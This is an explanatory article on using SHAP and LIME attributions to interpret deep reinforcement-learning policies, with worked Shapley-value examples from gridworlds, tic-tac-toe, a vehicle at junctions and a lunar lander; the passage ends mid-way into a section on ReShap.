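# SHAP and LIME explanations of deep reinforcement-learning policies, and what very small attributions mean

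## How SHAP and LIME are applied to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Training produces a policy, the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes this function, and an engineer can tell almost nothing from the network's weights about why a robot leaned left or a trading program sold.

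SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are two general methods for getting some idea of how a network's inputs affect its output. The user picks one situation and one number that the network computes in it, called the explained output. The method then assigns each input an attribution, a number for that input's effect on the explained output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016, and Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. Both methods have mostly been used on classifiers, and researchers borrowed them for policies.

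Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning differ in how much they cover SHAP and LIME. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024 and found 54 that explain single actions by the importance of the inputs. Of those, 13 use SHAP and 3 use LIME. Most of the others draw saliency maps, which are heat maps over the pixels of an image and don't help when the agent observes a list of sensor readings. The survey also has six entries that use SHAP to describe a policy over whole episodes, but four of them are papers already among the 13. The section on input importance in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) discusses perturbation, gradients and attention but doesn't mention SHAP or LIME. SHAP therefore seems a fairly common choice for policies with numerical inputs, while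 LIME is rare, so there is little evidence on how LIME behaves with policies.

### What a policy puts out

At each time step the agent observes a state, here a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

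$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1 .$$

SHAP and LIME are applied after training, when the policy network is fixed. Both methods need a single number to explain, and a policy network produces several that could be used.

The action itself is the wrong output to explain when a policy picks from a short list of actions, even though it is the most obvious choice. Software stores such actions as index numbers, say 0 for left, 1 for brake and 2 for right. SHAP averages outputs, and the average of "left" and "right" would be "brake". Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that sums of discrete actions have no meaning in general, and they explain the probability of one chosen action instead.

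Probabilities come out of the last step of many policy networks. The network first computes an unbounded score for each action, the logit $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} .$$

SHAP and LIME can explain either an action's probability or its logit, which are on different scales. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an input that raises all the logits equally gets an attribution for each logit but has no effect on the policy's choice of action.

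Some agents use a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs action values, or Q-values, instead of probabilities. The network estimates the Q-values of all actions at once. Each one is the return the agent would expect if it took that action now and followed its policy afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Explaining a Q-value therefore means explaining a predicted return. The choice of action depends on the differences between the Q-values, and one input may raise or lower all of them without changing their order.

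Robots and vehicles mostly need continuous actions, such as a torque for each motor. Averaging these actions is harmless, because the average of two torques is also a torque. In a common design, the network computes the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains that mean. If the action is a vector, each component has its own set of attributions. For example, a simulated four-legged "ant" robot used in the literature has 27 inputs and 8 motor torques, which makes 216 attributions for a single state.

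### The Shapley value, worked out for two inputs

SHAP borrows its definition of a fair attribution from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they earn together. For a policy the players are the $n$ inputs, and the earnings are the explained output. Write $F$ for the set of all inputs and $v(C)$ for the explained output when only the inputs in the subset $C$ are known. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

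$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr).$$

The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average change in the output when input $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the attributions add up to the total change, inputs with equal effects get equal values, an input that never changes $v$ gets zero, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their attributions.

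Beechey, Smith and Şimşek's 2025 paper has an example small enough to work out by hand. A vehicle reaches a junction where a sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Its policy takes the arrow and the distance as its two inputs and turns right with probability 1. At the next junction, the arrow points left, the distance is 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left. When neither input is known, the probability of a right turn is 0.5.

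With two inputs there are only two orders, so each term gets a weight of one half. What remains open is the behaviour of the vehicle when it knows the distance and not the arrow. Suppose first that the distance is useless on its own, so that the probability stays at 0.5. Then

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\bigr]=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0 .$$

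Suppose instead that the distance alone is enough to determine the turn. Each input then adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each averages 0.25.

| What the distance settles on its own | P(right), both known | Arrow only | Distance only | Neither | Value of arrow | Value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

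In both rows the two values add up to 0.5, which is the output (1) minus the output with nothing known (0.5). This holds for any number of inputs. In any single order of revealing, the steps lead from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(F)$ without a gap, so their sum is $v(F)-v(\varnothing)$, and an average over orders keeps that sum. Hence

$$f(s)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i ,$$

where $f(s)$ is the explained output in state $s$. In practice $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline output: the average explained output over the background data, a store of states usually recorded while the agent runs. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, put it in terms of control: the agent's action is its average action plus the SHAP values of all its inputs.

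The same calculation for a left turn gives −0.5 and 0 in the first row, and −0.25 and −0.25 in the second. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whichever inputs are known, so each input's values must add up to zero across all the actions.

The vehicle behaves identically in both rows. The attributions differ only because the assumption about missing inputs differs. SHAP needs such an assumption because a network with two inputs cannot run with only one, and there are two standard choices.

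Marginal replacement fills in absent inputs from the background data, ignoring the values of the inputs that stay. If a network's output depends only on the arrow, this method produces the first row of the table. In doing so, it tries combinations that don't occur on this route, such as a right arrow at 2 miles.

Conditional replacement fills in absent inputs only with values that occur together with the inputs that are kept. On this route, 10 miles always comes with a right arrow, so the same network belongs in the second row, and the distance gets half the credit even though the network doesn't use it.

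The standard SHAP software uses marginal replacement, as Beechey and colleagues (2023) point out. Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement suits a policy better.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs $v(C)$ for all $2^n$ subsets of the inputs. That is four subsets for the vehicle and more than 134 million for the ant, which has 27 inputs, and each $v(C)$ is an average over many states. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, instead uses a sample of subsets and a regression. Engelhardt and colleagues describe the following procedure for policies.

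1. Run the trained agent and store the states it visits. Engelhardt's group recorded ten episodes per agent, which gave about 1,700 states for a lunar lander and 10,000 for each simulated robot. They then cut this store down to a smaller background set, either by random choice or by grouping similar states and keeping the centres of the groups.
2. Draw a number of subsets of the inputs. Each subset is a string $z$ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for an input that is present and a 0 for one that is absent.
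3. Turn each string into something the network can process. Present inputs keep their values from the state under explanation, and absent inputs take values from the background set. Run the policy on these artificial states and record the explained output.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the ones and zeros as its variables:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi_j z_j .$$

The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the SHAP values. For them to approximate Shapley values the fit must weight the subsets in a particular way. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the weight of a subset $C$ as proportional to

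$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)},\qquad 0<|C|<n .$$

Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With eight inputs, a subset of one weighs twenty times as much as a subset of four. This makes sense because revealing or hiding a single input isolates its effect better than swapping half of them at once. The formula would divide by zero for the empty and full subsets, so a constraint covers them instead, requiring the coefficients to add up to exactly $v(F)-v(\varnothing)$.

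The vehicle shows that the regression gives back the right numbers. Take the second row of the table. The two one-input subsets have equal weight, and each raises the output by 0.5 over the baseline, so the task is to make

$$(0.5-\phi_{\text{arrow}})^2+(0.5-\phi_{\text{distance}})^2$$

as small as possible while the two values add up to 0.5. The solution is 0.25 for each. In the first row the values 0.5 and 0 fit perfectly.

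The constraint guarantees additivity even if the subsets were poorly sampled, so a correct sum does not prove that the individual attributions are correct. The values also depend on the background set as much as on the network. If the background set contains only states in which the agent does the same thing, the baseline output will be close to every output being explained.

KernelSHAP is also slow because it computes the attributions for each state from scratch. Several papers on policies instead use DeepSHAP, an approximation specific to neural networks. Beechey and Şimşek train a second network to predict the Shapley values for all states, and this network can keep learning if the policy changes.

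### LIME

LIME uses small changes to the state rather than subsets of features. It fits a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the policy near one state. For images or text, LIME switches patches or words on and off. For tabular states, which are lists of numbers, it follows these steps.

1. Perturb the state. Generate many artificial states around it, for instance by adding random noise to each number.
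2. Query the policy. Run the network on every artificial state and record the explained output, which again has to be one number, such as the probability of one action.
3. Weight the results by distance. A common choice gives the artificial state $s_k$ the weight $w_k=\exp(-d(s,s_k)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is a distance and the user sets the width $\sigma$.
4. Fit a linear model with few inputs. The fit makes the weighted error

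$$\sum_k w_k\Bigl(f(s_k)-b_0-\sum_i b_i\,s_{k,i}\Bigr)^2$$

small, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the coefficients $b_i$ at zero.

The remaining coefficients are the explanation. Saulières describes the same core method, which perturbs points, weights them by distance, and fits a linear model whose coefficients measure influence.

Some attributions are exactly zero because the last step keeps only a few inputs, so that a person can read the result. If two inputs carry much the same information, the fit may keep one and drop the other, and the zero then results from the user's choice of a short list. Setting the limit to the full number of inputs removes this source of zeros.

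LIME does not share SHAP's additivity, so $b_0+\sum_i b_i s_i$ need not equal the policy's actual output in the state, or even come near it. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) therefore advises users to know the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely it imitates the original model around the state in question. The usual measure is a weighted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the policy's outputs that the linear model reproduces. Computing it takes little extra work because the fit has already produced everything it needs. Without it, the coefficients are hard to interpret, as a radar-scheduling agent discussed later shows.

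### A slope and a difference

KernelSHAP grew out of the linear version of LIME, and both methods end in a weighted linear fit, but the variables in the fit differ. KernelSHAP's variables are ones and zeros that mark each input as present or absent, so a coefficient is the change in output when that input takes its actual value instead of background values. For tabular states, LIME's variables are the measured quantities themselves, so a coefficient is a slope, the change in output per unit of the input.

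For example, a policy might keep a pendulum upright by commanding a motor torque of $\tanh(5x)$ against the tilt, where $x$ is the tilt in radians. This function rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, the motor's maximum torque. The background data are split evenly between left and right tilts, so the baseline output is 0.

When the pendulum stands upright, at $x=0$, the torque is 0, and so is the SHAP value, because the output equals the baseline. The slope is 5, its largest value, and LIME with a narrow neighbourhood will recover it. At a tilt of 1 radian, the torque is 0.9999, and so is the SHAP value, because the tilt is the only input. The slope has fallen to about 0.0009, because the motor is already almost at its limit and a slightly different tilt would barely change the torque.

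The same policy therefore yields a tiny SHAP value and a large LIME coefficient in one state, and the reverse in another. Both methods are working correctly, but they make different comparisons. In the second case, SHAP compares the state with the whole range of stored states and attributes the entire torque to the tilt. LIME compares the state with its immediate neighbours, among which the torque hardly varies, so the coefficient is only 0.0009. This does not mean that the policy ignores the tilt.

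For a linear policy there is an exact conversion. If the output is $b_0+\sum_i b_i s_i$, then marginal replacement gives

$$\phi_i=b_i\,(s_i-\bar{s}_i),$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average of input $i$ over the background data, and LIME without a sparsity limit simply returns $b_i$. Suppose the torque is 3 times the tilt plus 0.2 times the angular velocity, and in the current state the tilt is 0.01 above its average and the velocity 5 above its own. The slopes are 3 and 0.2. The SHAP values are 0.03 and 1.0. Even the ranking of the two inputs has flipped.

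SHAP and LIME also report values in different units. SHAP values are in the units of the explained output, here torque. LIME coefficients are in torque per radian, so if the engineer switches the sensor to degrees, the tilt coefficient drops from 3 to about 0.05 even though the policy hasn't changed. Dividing each input by its standard deviation before the fit partly fixes this, and the coefficient then gives the change in torque per standard deviation. Some users instead sort the inputs into bins first, which makes the coefficient a contrast between bins and more like a SHAP value. The size of a LIME coefficient therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the inputs were prepared. For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare the heights of SHAP and LIME bars in one chart. Comparing ranks is somewhat safer, though the linear example shows that even ranks can disagree for good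 reasons.

### Three ways to rely on an input

People who compute attributions for a policy mostly want to know whether the agent relies on some input. That question can mean at least three things, and small attributions are much more informative about some of them than others.

Functional dependence is the weakest kind of dependence. A policy depends functionally on an input if some change to that input changes the output in at least one state. Suppose the vehicle at the junction has a rain sensor, and rain lowers the probability of a right turn from 0.99 to 0.98. The policy depends functionally on the sensor, but if the vehicle always takes the most probable action, it turns right whether or not it rains. The function $f(X_1,X_2)=X_1$, which Beechey and colleagues use in their 2025 paper, does not depend functionally on $X_2$, but conditional replacement will still give $X_2$ a non-zero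 Shapley value if the two inputs are correlated.

Behavioural reliance also requires that changing the input changes the agent's actions in states it visits. A vehicle that follows arrows relies on the arrow at the first junction in this sense, because it goes left when the arrow is reversed. Dependence that appears only in states the agent never reaches is not behavioural reliance. A neural network may have plenty of this dependence, because training shapes its outputs only where there were data.

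Performance reliance is how much the return falls when the input is withheld. At the first junction it does not fall, because both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. With a reward of −1 for each turn and 10 for arrival, the return is 8 whether the vehicle goes right, left or at random. At the second junction, the left turn gives a return of 9, while the right turn leads off the map, ends the trip and gives −1. A vehicle that has to guess gets 4 on average, so withholding the sign here lowers the return by 5.

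If withholding an input lowers the return, the agent must have acted differently somewhere, which means the policy's output must have changed. Performance reliance therefore implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. The table above attributes the probability of a right turn. The arrow receives up to 0.5 at a junction where it makes no difference to the return, and the attributions would be the same if a wrong turn there caused a crash. Beechey and colleagues (2023) conclude that, for policies in general, Shapley values explain the decision but carry no information about what it was worth.

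Measuring how an input affects performance requires running the agent. The simplest method is blinding, which means running the trained agent with one input replaced by a fixed value. Engelhardt and colleagues used the input's average and measured the return over 100 episodes per input. Blinding tests the existing agent. Training a new agent without the input instead tests whether the task can be done without it, and the results may differ because an agent may well rely on a sensor that a differently trained agent would not need.

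## A gridworld and a game of tic-tac-toe where the correct attributions are zero

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real robot, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation of its behaviour is right. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues used games small enough to calculate the correct attributions exactly. In two of these games, the correct attributions for some output are all zero, and we can see why with a little arithmetic.

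### A grid where the agent always goes north

Gridworld-A is two squares wide and three squares high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, with equal probability, and the two top squares are goals. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching a goal gives +10, and rewards are not discounted. The agent observes its x and y coordinates. North is the best move everywhere.

| State | x | y | Probability of going north | Value of going north |
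|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom left) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 (bottom right) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 (middle left) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 (middle right) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The policy goes north with probability 1 in every square, so the average probability over any group of squares is also 1. Revealing a coordinate never changes this average, so both attributions are exactly zero in all four states. These zeros are correct because the agent would do just as well without its coordinates.

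The action value of going north is a different matter. Each episode passes through one bottom square and one middle square, so the four states are equally likely. With neither coordinate known, the average value is (8 + 8 + 9 + 9)/4 = 8.5. Suppose the agent is in state 1 and y comes first. Knowing that y is 1 leaves states 1 and 2, both worth 8, so the value drops by 0.5. If x comes first, states 1 and 3 remain, and their average is still 8.5. Adding y then leaves only state 1, and the value again drops by 0.5. Hence

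$$\phi_y=\tfrac12\bigl[(8-8.5)+(8-8.5)\bigr]=-0.5,\qquad \phi_x=\tfrac12\bigl[(8.5-8.5)+(8-8)\bigr]=0 .$$

In the middle row, y gets +0.5 instead. These numbers correctly explain a predicted return, which is lower when the goal is further away. They are not evidence that the agent uses y to choose its moves, because y determines the distance to the goal whether or not the policy depends on it.

Anyone explaining a DQN faces the same problem, because its outputs are action values. Going east has a value of 7 in the bottom row and 8 in the middle row, so north is better by exactly 1 in all four states. Explaining this difference again gives y an attribution of zero.

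### A game that always ends in a draw

In tic-tac-toe the agent plays crosses against an opponent that uses minimax, a standard method for perfect play. The agent can't beat this opponent, so the reward is −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Each of the nine squares is one input, with the value cross, nought or empty.

An agent that plays optimally always draws, so the optimal value function is 0 in every position it meets. Its average is also 0 whichever squares are known, so all nine attributions for the value function are zero.

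Attributions of zero look absurd in the tic-tac-toe position that the paper uses. The opponent threatens to complete a line, and the agent loses unless it takes the bottom-centre square. The agent needs information about the board to identify this move. Suppose its policy makes the move with probability 1. The average probability over all the positions it meets is lower, because in many of them another move is right or the square is already taken. By additivity, the attributions for this move's probability must then add up to more than zero.

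An engineer who applied SHAP to the value function would see nine zeros and could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the agent ignores the board. A trained network's outputs would probably be near zero rather than exactly zero, so the nine attributions would be tiny. In Gridworld-A the engineer could make the opposite mistake, because SHAP applied to the value function gives a clearly non-zero attribution to an input the policy doesn't need. A zero attribution is evidence only about the output being explained, which here is the value function and not the policy.

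Both games are extreme, since one has a constant policy and the other a constant value function. But Beechey and colleagues also built a random gridworld with 80 states, and there too the attributions for the value function differed persistently from the features' contributions to the agent's performance. Explaining a value function is not unusual, and their 2025 paper lists several applied studies that did so with SHAP, on power-grid emergencies and traffic signals.

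### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Explaining the policy instead of the value function solves only part of the problem, because an input can determine the action and still contribute nothing to the return. The arrow at the first junction in the vehicle example is such an input.

Beechey and colleagues built their 2025 framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), around this distinction. The framework's three targets are behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The Shapley formula is the same for all three, and only the definition of $v(C)$ changes.

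Behaviour is the agent's choice of action. For action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a),$$

where $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the known inputs. The formula averages the action's probability over all the states that match what is known. For continuous actions, the mean action replaces the probability.

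Predictions are estimates of the return, made by the agent or by an observer. The formula is the same average, with the estimate $\hat v^\pi$ in place of the action's probability:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s').$$

Outcomes are what the agent actually achieves, for which the authors use the expected return:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G_t\mid S_t=s\bigr].$$

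Here $\mu$ is the policy that acts on partial information whenever the agent is in state $s$, with the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ from the behaviour formula, and follows the original policy in all other states. The outcome formula therefore includes the losses from mistakes the agent makes when information is missing, whereas in the prediction formula the agent's behaviour is fixed and only the estimate lacks information.

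A slightly larger grid in the 2025 paper shows how this works. It has two columns and four rows, with no square above the bottom-left corner. An agent in that corner must go east once and then north three times, for a return of 6. From every other square it goes north. The agent spends one seventh of its time in the corner, so without its coordinates it goes east with probability 1/7 and otherwise bumps into the gap, losing 1 each time. It needs seven attempts on average to leave the corner, and its expected return falls to 0.

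If the agent knows y, it must be in the bottom row. It is in the right-hand square of that row twice as often as in the corner, so it goes east with probability 1/3 and its return is 4. Knowing x is enough on its own, because an optimal agent visits no other square in the left column. The attributions are

$$\phi_x=\tfrac12\bigl[(6-0)+(6-4)\bigr]=4,\qquad \phi_y=\tfrac12\bigl[(4-0)+(6-6)\bigr]=2 .$$

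In the square to the right of the corner, the same calculation gives only 1/3 for x and −1/6 for y. North is already the likely guess there, and a wrong guess wastes one move. The value for y is negative because an agent that knows it is in the bottom row is more likely to go east, which is wrong in this square.

The table compares the three targets for the earlier examples. The vehicle example is from the previous section and uses the vehicle's first junction and conditional replacement.

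| Example | Behaviour | Outcomes | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-A, state 1, going north | x: 0, y: 0 | x: 0, y: 0 | x: 0, y: −0.5 |
| Vehicle at the first junction, turning right | arrow: 0.25, distance: 0.25 | both 0 | both −0.25 |
| Tic-tac-toe, forced block | positive in total | largest for the opponent's two squares | all 0 |

The vehicle's predictions are negative because the sign at the first junction identifies the state further from the destination. The vehicle's expected return there is 8, compared with an average of 8.5 over the two junctions.

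The formula for outcome attributions withholds inputs only in the state being explained. In later states the agent has all its information again and can often recover, so an input may get a small attribution in each state even though the agent would do very badly if it lost that input permanently. The 2023 paper also has a version that withholds inputs in every state. This is closer to blinding the agent, although it averages the policy over matching states instead of feeding the network a fixed value.

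A high attribution for the best action also does not guarantee a large contribution to the return. In one state of Gridworld-C, another grid from the 2023 paper, x adds more than y to the probability of the best move, but both contribute equally to performance because x also adds to the probability of the worst move.

People can easily find a plausible explanation for almost any set of attributions. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues explained at some length why a simulated taxi's y coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x coordinate. Two years later they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

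The 2025 paper proves that, for any agent, the signed attributions for behaviour and predictions average to zero if one uses conditional replacement and weights the states by how often the agent visits them. In Gridworld-A, for example, the prediction attribution for y is −0.5 in two states and +0.5 in the other two, so its average is zero. This happens because, for any set of known inputs $C$, the weighted average of $v(C)$ over the states equals the overall average output, so the differences in the Shapley formula cancel. A chart of signed averages would therefore be flat even for an agent that depends heavily on every sensor. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation.

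### Marginal or conditional replacement

All three formulas use conditional replacement. The marginal version of the behaviour formula is

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s')\,\pi\bigl((s_C,s'_{\bar C}),a\bigr),$$

where $\bar C$ contains the unknown inputs, whose values come from a randomly chosen state $s'$. In Gridworld-A both versions give the same answer, because x and y are independent and every combination in the bottom two rows is a real square. They differ when inputs are correlated, as a robot's joint angles and speeds usually are.

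Suppose a robot gripper has two contact sensors, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which reads 1 half the time. They agree in 90% of states. The gripper closes with probability $X_1$, so the policy doesn't use the second sensor. When both sensors read 1, the probability of closing is 1, compared with a baseline of 0.5.

With marginal replacement, knowing only $X_2$ leaves the probability at 0.5. The first sensor gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. With conditional replacement, knowing that $X_2=1$ makes it 90% likely that $X_1=1$ too, and so

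$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.3,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0.5)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.2 .$$

The unused sensor receives two fifths of the credit.

Now suppose instead that the sensors always agree and the network commands a torque of $10(X_2-X_1)$. The torque is 0 in every state the gripper meets, so conditional replacement gives zero to both inputs. Marginal replacement also tries states in which the sensors disagree. If only $X_1=1$ is known, the absent $X_2$ is 0 half the time, and the average torque is −5. If only $X_2=1$ is known, it is +5. The attributions are

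$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(-5-0)+(0-5)\bigr]=-5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(5-0)+(0+5)\bigr]=5 .$$

| Explained output, with both sensors at 1 | How often the sensors agree | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 90% of states | 0.5 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| $10(X_2-X_1)$ | Always | −5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

Conditional replacement can therefore misrepresent which inputs the network uses, by crediting an input that has no effect on the network or giving zero to two inputs that have large effects. The zeros in the second row would be especially misleading if a sensor broke, because the torque would jump to 10 or −10. But as long as both sensors work, the marginal values of −5 and 5 describe a reaction that never occurs.

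Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional form because they want to know how the agent would act with less information. The conditional average is closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than any other policy that uses only the known inputs. Their proof splits the error into two parts. One comes from differences among states that share the same known inputs, and no policy limited to those inputs can reduce it. The other is the squared distance from the conditional average, which is zero when the policy equals that average.

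They also considered training a new agent for each set of inputs, but the attributions would then explain a different agent, especially if the original was far from optimal. Overwriting unknown inputs with a placeholder wouldn't work either, because a network trained without placeholders hasn't learned to treat them as missing information.

They object to marginal replacement because a policy's output has no clear meaning in a state that cannot exist. They also doubt that giving unused inputs zero attribution is much of an advantage in practice, since neural networks tend to use every available input to some degree, and inputs with exactly no effect are rare outside contrived examples.

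Beechey and colleagues cite two 2020 papers, one by Sundararajan and Najmi and one by Janzing and colleagues, for the opposing argument that an unused input should get zero. This seems right if the question is what the network uses. When two inputs always move together, finding out which one the network depends on requires changing one while holding the other fixed, which means running the network on a state the agent never meets. The rarity of exact zeros isn't a strong objection either, because if a linear policy gives an input a very small weight, the input's marginal attribution will also be small, while its conditional attribution may be large purely because of a correlation.

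Marginal replacement is therefore better for finding which inputs the function depends on, while conditional replacement is better for asking how well the known inputs determine what the agent does in the states it visits. The 2025 paper leaves the choice to the user, provided they understand the assumptions.

A third approach uses the causal relations between inputs. If one input completely determines another, ordinary Shapley values may split the credit between them, but a causal version can assign it to the first. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas compared the two methods for a robot in their 2022 paper, *Causal versus marginal Shapley values for robotic lever manipulation controlled using deep reinforcement learning*. Causal values require a correct account of how the inputs affect one another, which a policy network doesn't provide.

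### Approximating the values with neural networks

Calculating Shapley values exactly is too slow for all but small problems. In November 2025 Beechey and Şimşek published FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to approximate both the conditional averages and the Shapley values.

1. Run the agent and store the states it visits.
2. Train one network to predict action probabilities from incomplete states. For each stored state, choose a random subset of inputs to keep and overwrite the others with a value that never occurs in real states. The training target is the policy's probability in the complete state. Several states may look identical once some inputs are hidden, so the network cannot match all their targets and learns the average instead. This average is exactly the conditional $v(C)$.
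3. Train another network to output the attributions of all inputs for a given state and action. It minimises the same weighted squared error as KernelSHAP, but over many states at once.
4. Add an equal correction to every attribution, so that the sum matches the difference between the policy's output and the baseline output.

The placeholder in step 2 avoids the earlier objection because this network has learned what the placeholder means. The correction in step 4 matters for very small attributions. If the network's attributions add up to the wrong total, the correction spreads the difference equally across all inputs, including those whose true value is zero.

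Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the expected return for every combination of a state and a set of known inputs. The network is trained with reinforcement learning, and the authors have no proof that this training converges.

In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the approximations can be compared with exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action probabilities with missing inputs, the expected returns and the outcome attributions. The attributions were less accurate when the earlier networks were also approximate, because those networks' errors carry over.

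The error below 0.01 is a mean squared error, so the bound allows a typical error of 0.1, five times as large as an attribution of 0.02. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound alone doesn't show whether a tiny attribution differs from zero.

Beechey and Şimşek also found low errors for behaviour and predictions in a version with 15 inputs and more than 100,000 states, which is about the practical limit for exact calculation. In their largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, they could check only whether training stabilised, which it did after roughly a million updates for each behaviour network. A low training loss at this size means that the attributions fit the first network's estimates of $v(C)$, which may be wrong.

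In one position from this largest game, the method gave roughly neutral values to the rows for guesses the agent hadn't made yet. The paper interprets this as a sign that irrelevant inputs correctly get zero. That is plausible, but an empty row isn't always irrelevant. In the 2025 framework paper's own version of Mastermind, the empty first row received large attributions for the agent's opening guess because it showed that the game was just starting.

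FastSVERL also has a simpler variant that skips the network in step 2. Whenever training needs a value of $v(C)$, the variant draws one stored state that matches the known inputs and uses the policy's output for that state. A single draw is noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was about as accurate as training with exact values of $v(C)$. It saved little time for outcomes, where the network for expected returns accounts for most of the computation.

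The networks were also trained alongside an agent that was still learning. When the networks got only one or two updates for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply as the agent's play improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low.

All these experiments used discrete actions and games with a finite number of states. With continuous sensor readings, two stored states will almost never match exactly, so the simpler variant would have no matching states to sample. Beechey and Şimşek suggest training another model to learn which states occur together, and any errors in that model would also affect the attributions.

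## A lunar lander with four commands: which output to explain when actions are discrete

LunarLander is a standard test problem in which an agent must land a small spacecraft softly between two flags. The agent observes eight inputs: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt, rate of rotation, and a contact sensor on each leg. At every step it gives one of four commands, numbered 0 (do nothing), 1 (fire the left engine), 2 (fire the main engine) and 3 (fire the right engine).

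In Gridworld-A, the attributions for an action value differed from those for the policy. The lander has several more outputs we could explain, and the same input can look decisive or irrelevant depending on which one we choose.

| Explained output | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Number of the command | None |
| Probability of one command | How do the inputs change the chance of this command? |
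| Logit of one command | How do the inputs change this command's raw score, before any comparison with the others? |
| Q-value of one command | How do the inputs change the return that the network predicts after this command? |
| Difference between two logits or two Q-values | Why this command and not that one? |

The output to explain is usually the probability of the command the agent chose. That command has to stay fixed while SHAP or LIME changes the inputs. Suppose the lander fires the left engine with probability 0.9, and after a change of tilt it fires the right engine with probability 0.9. The left engine's probability has fallen to 0.1 or less, but the highest of the four probabilities is still 0.9. A script that records the highest probability would therefore give the tilt an attribution of zero, even though changing the tilt changed the command.

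### SILVER and ReShap

A deep network is too large to work through by hand, so a simpler copy of a lander policy is useful. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) made several such copies in *ReShap*. Their method extends SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao proposed in 2025 for policies with two actions.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes SILVER, a method that treats the SHAP values of each recorded state as a point in space and sorts the points into as many clusters as there are actions. SILVER then finds boundary points halfway between two clusters, where the policy should be undecided. It maps these points back to states and fits a linear model to those states.

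With more than two actions, a point may lie near several clusters, and its position no longer determines which action the policy takes there. The 2025 paper handled this by running the policy on each boundary state and using the action it chose. But the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, yielded only 36 boundary points, one for each pair of actions. That seems very few for fitting a model of the whole policy.

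Mapping points back to states also assumes that each set of SHAP values belongs to only one state. In Gridworld-A, the attributions for the policy were zero for both coordinates in all four states, so they could not have been used to identify the state.

ReShap drops the clusters and boundary points:

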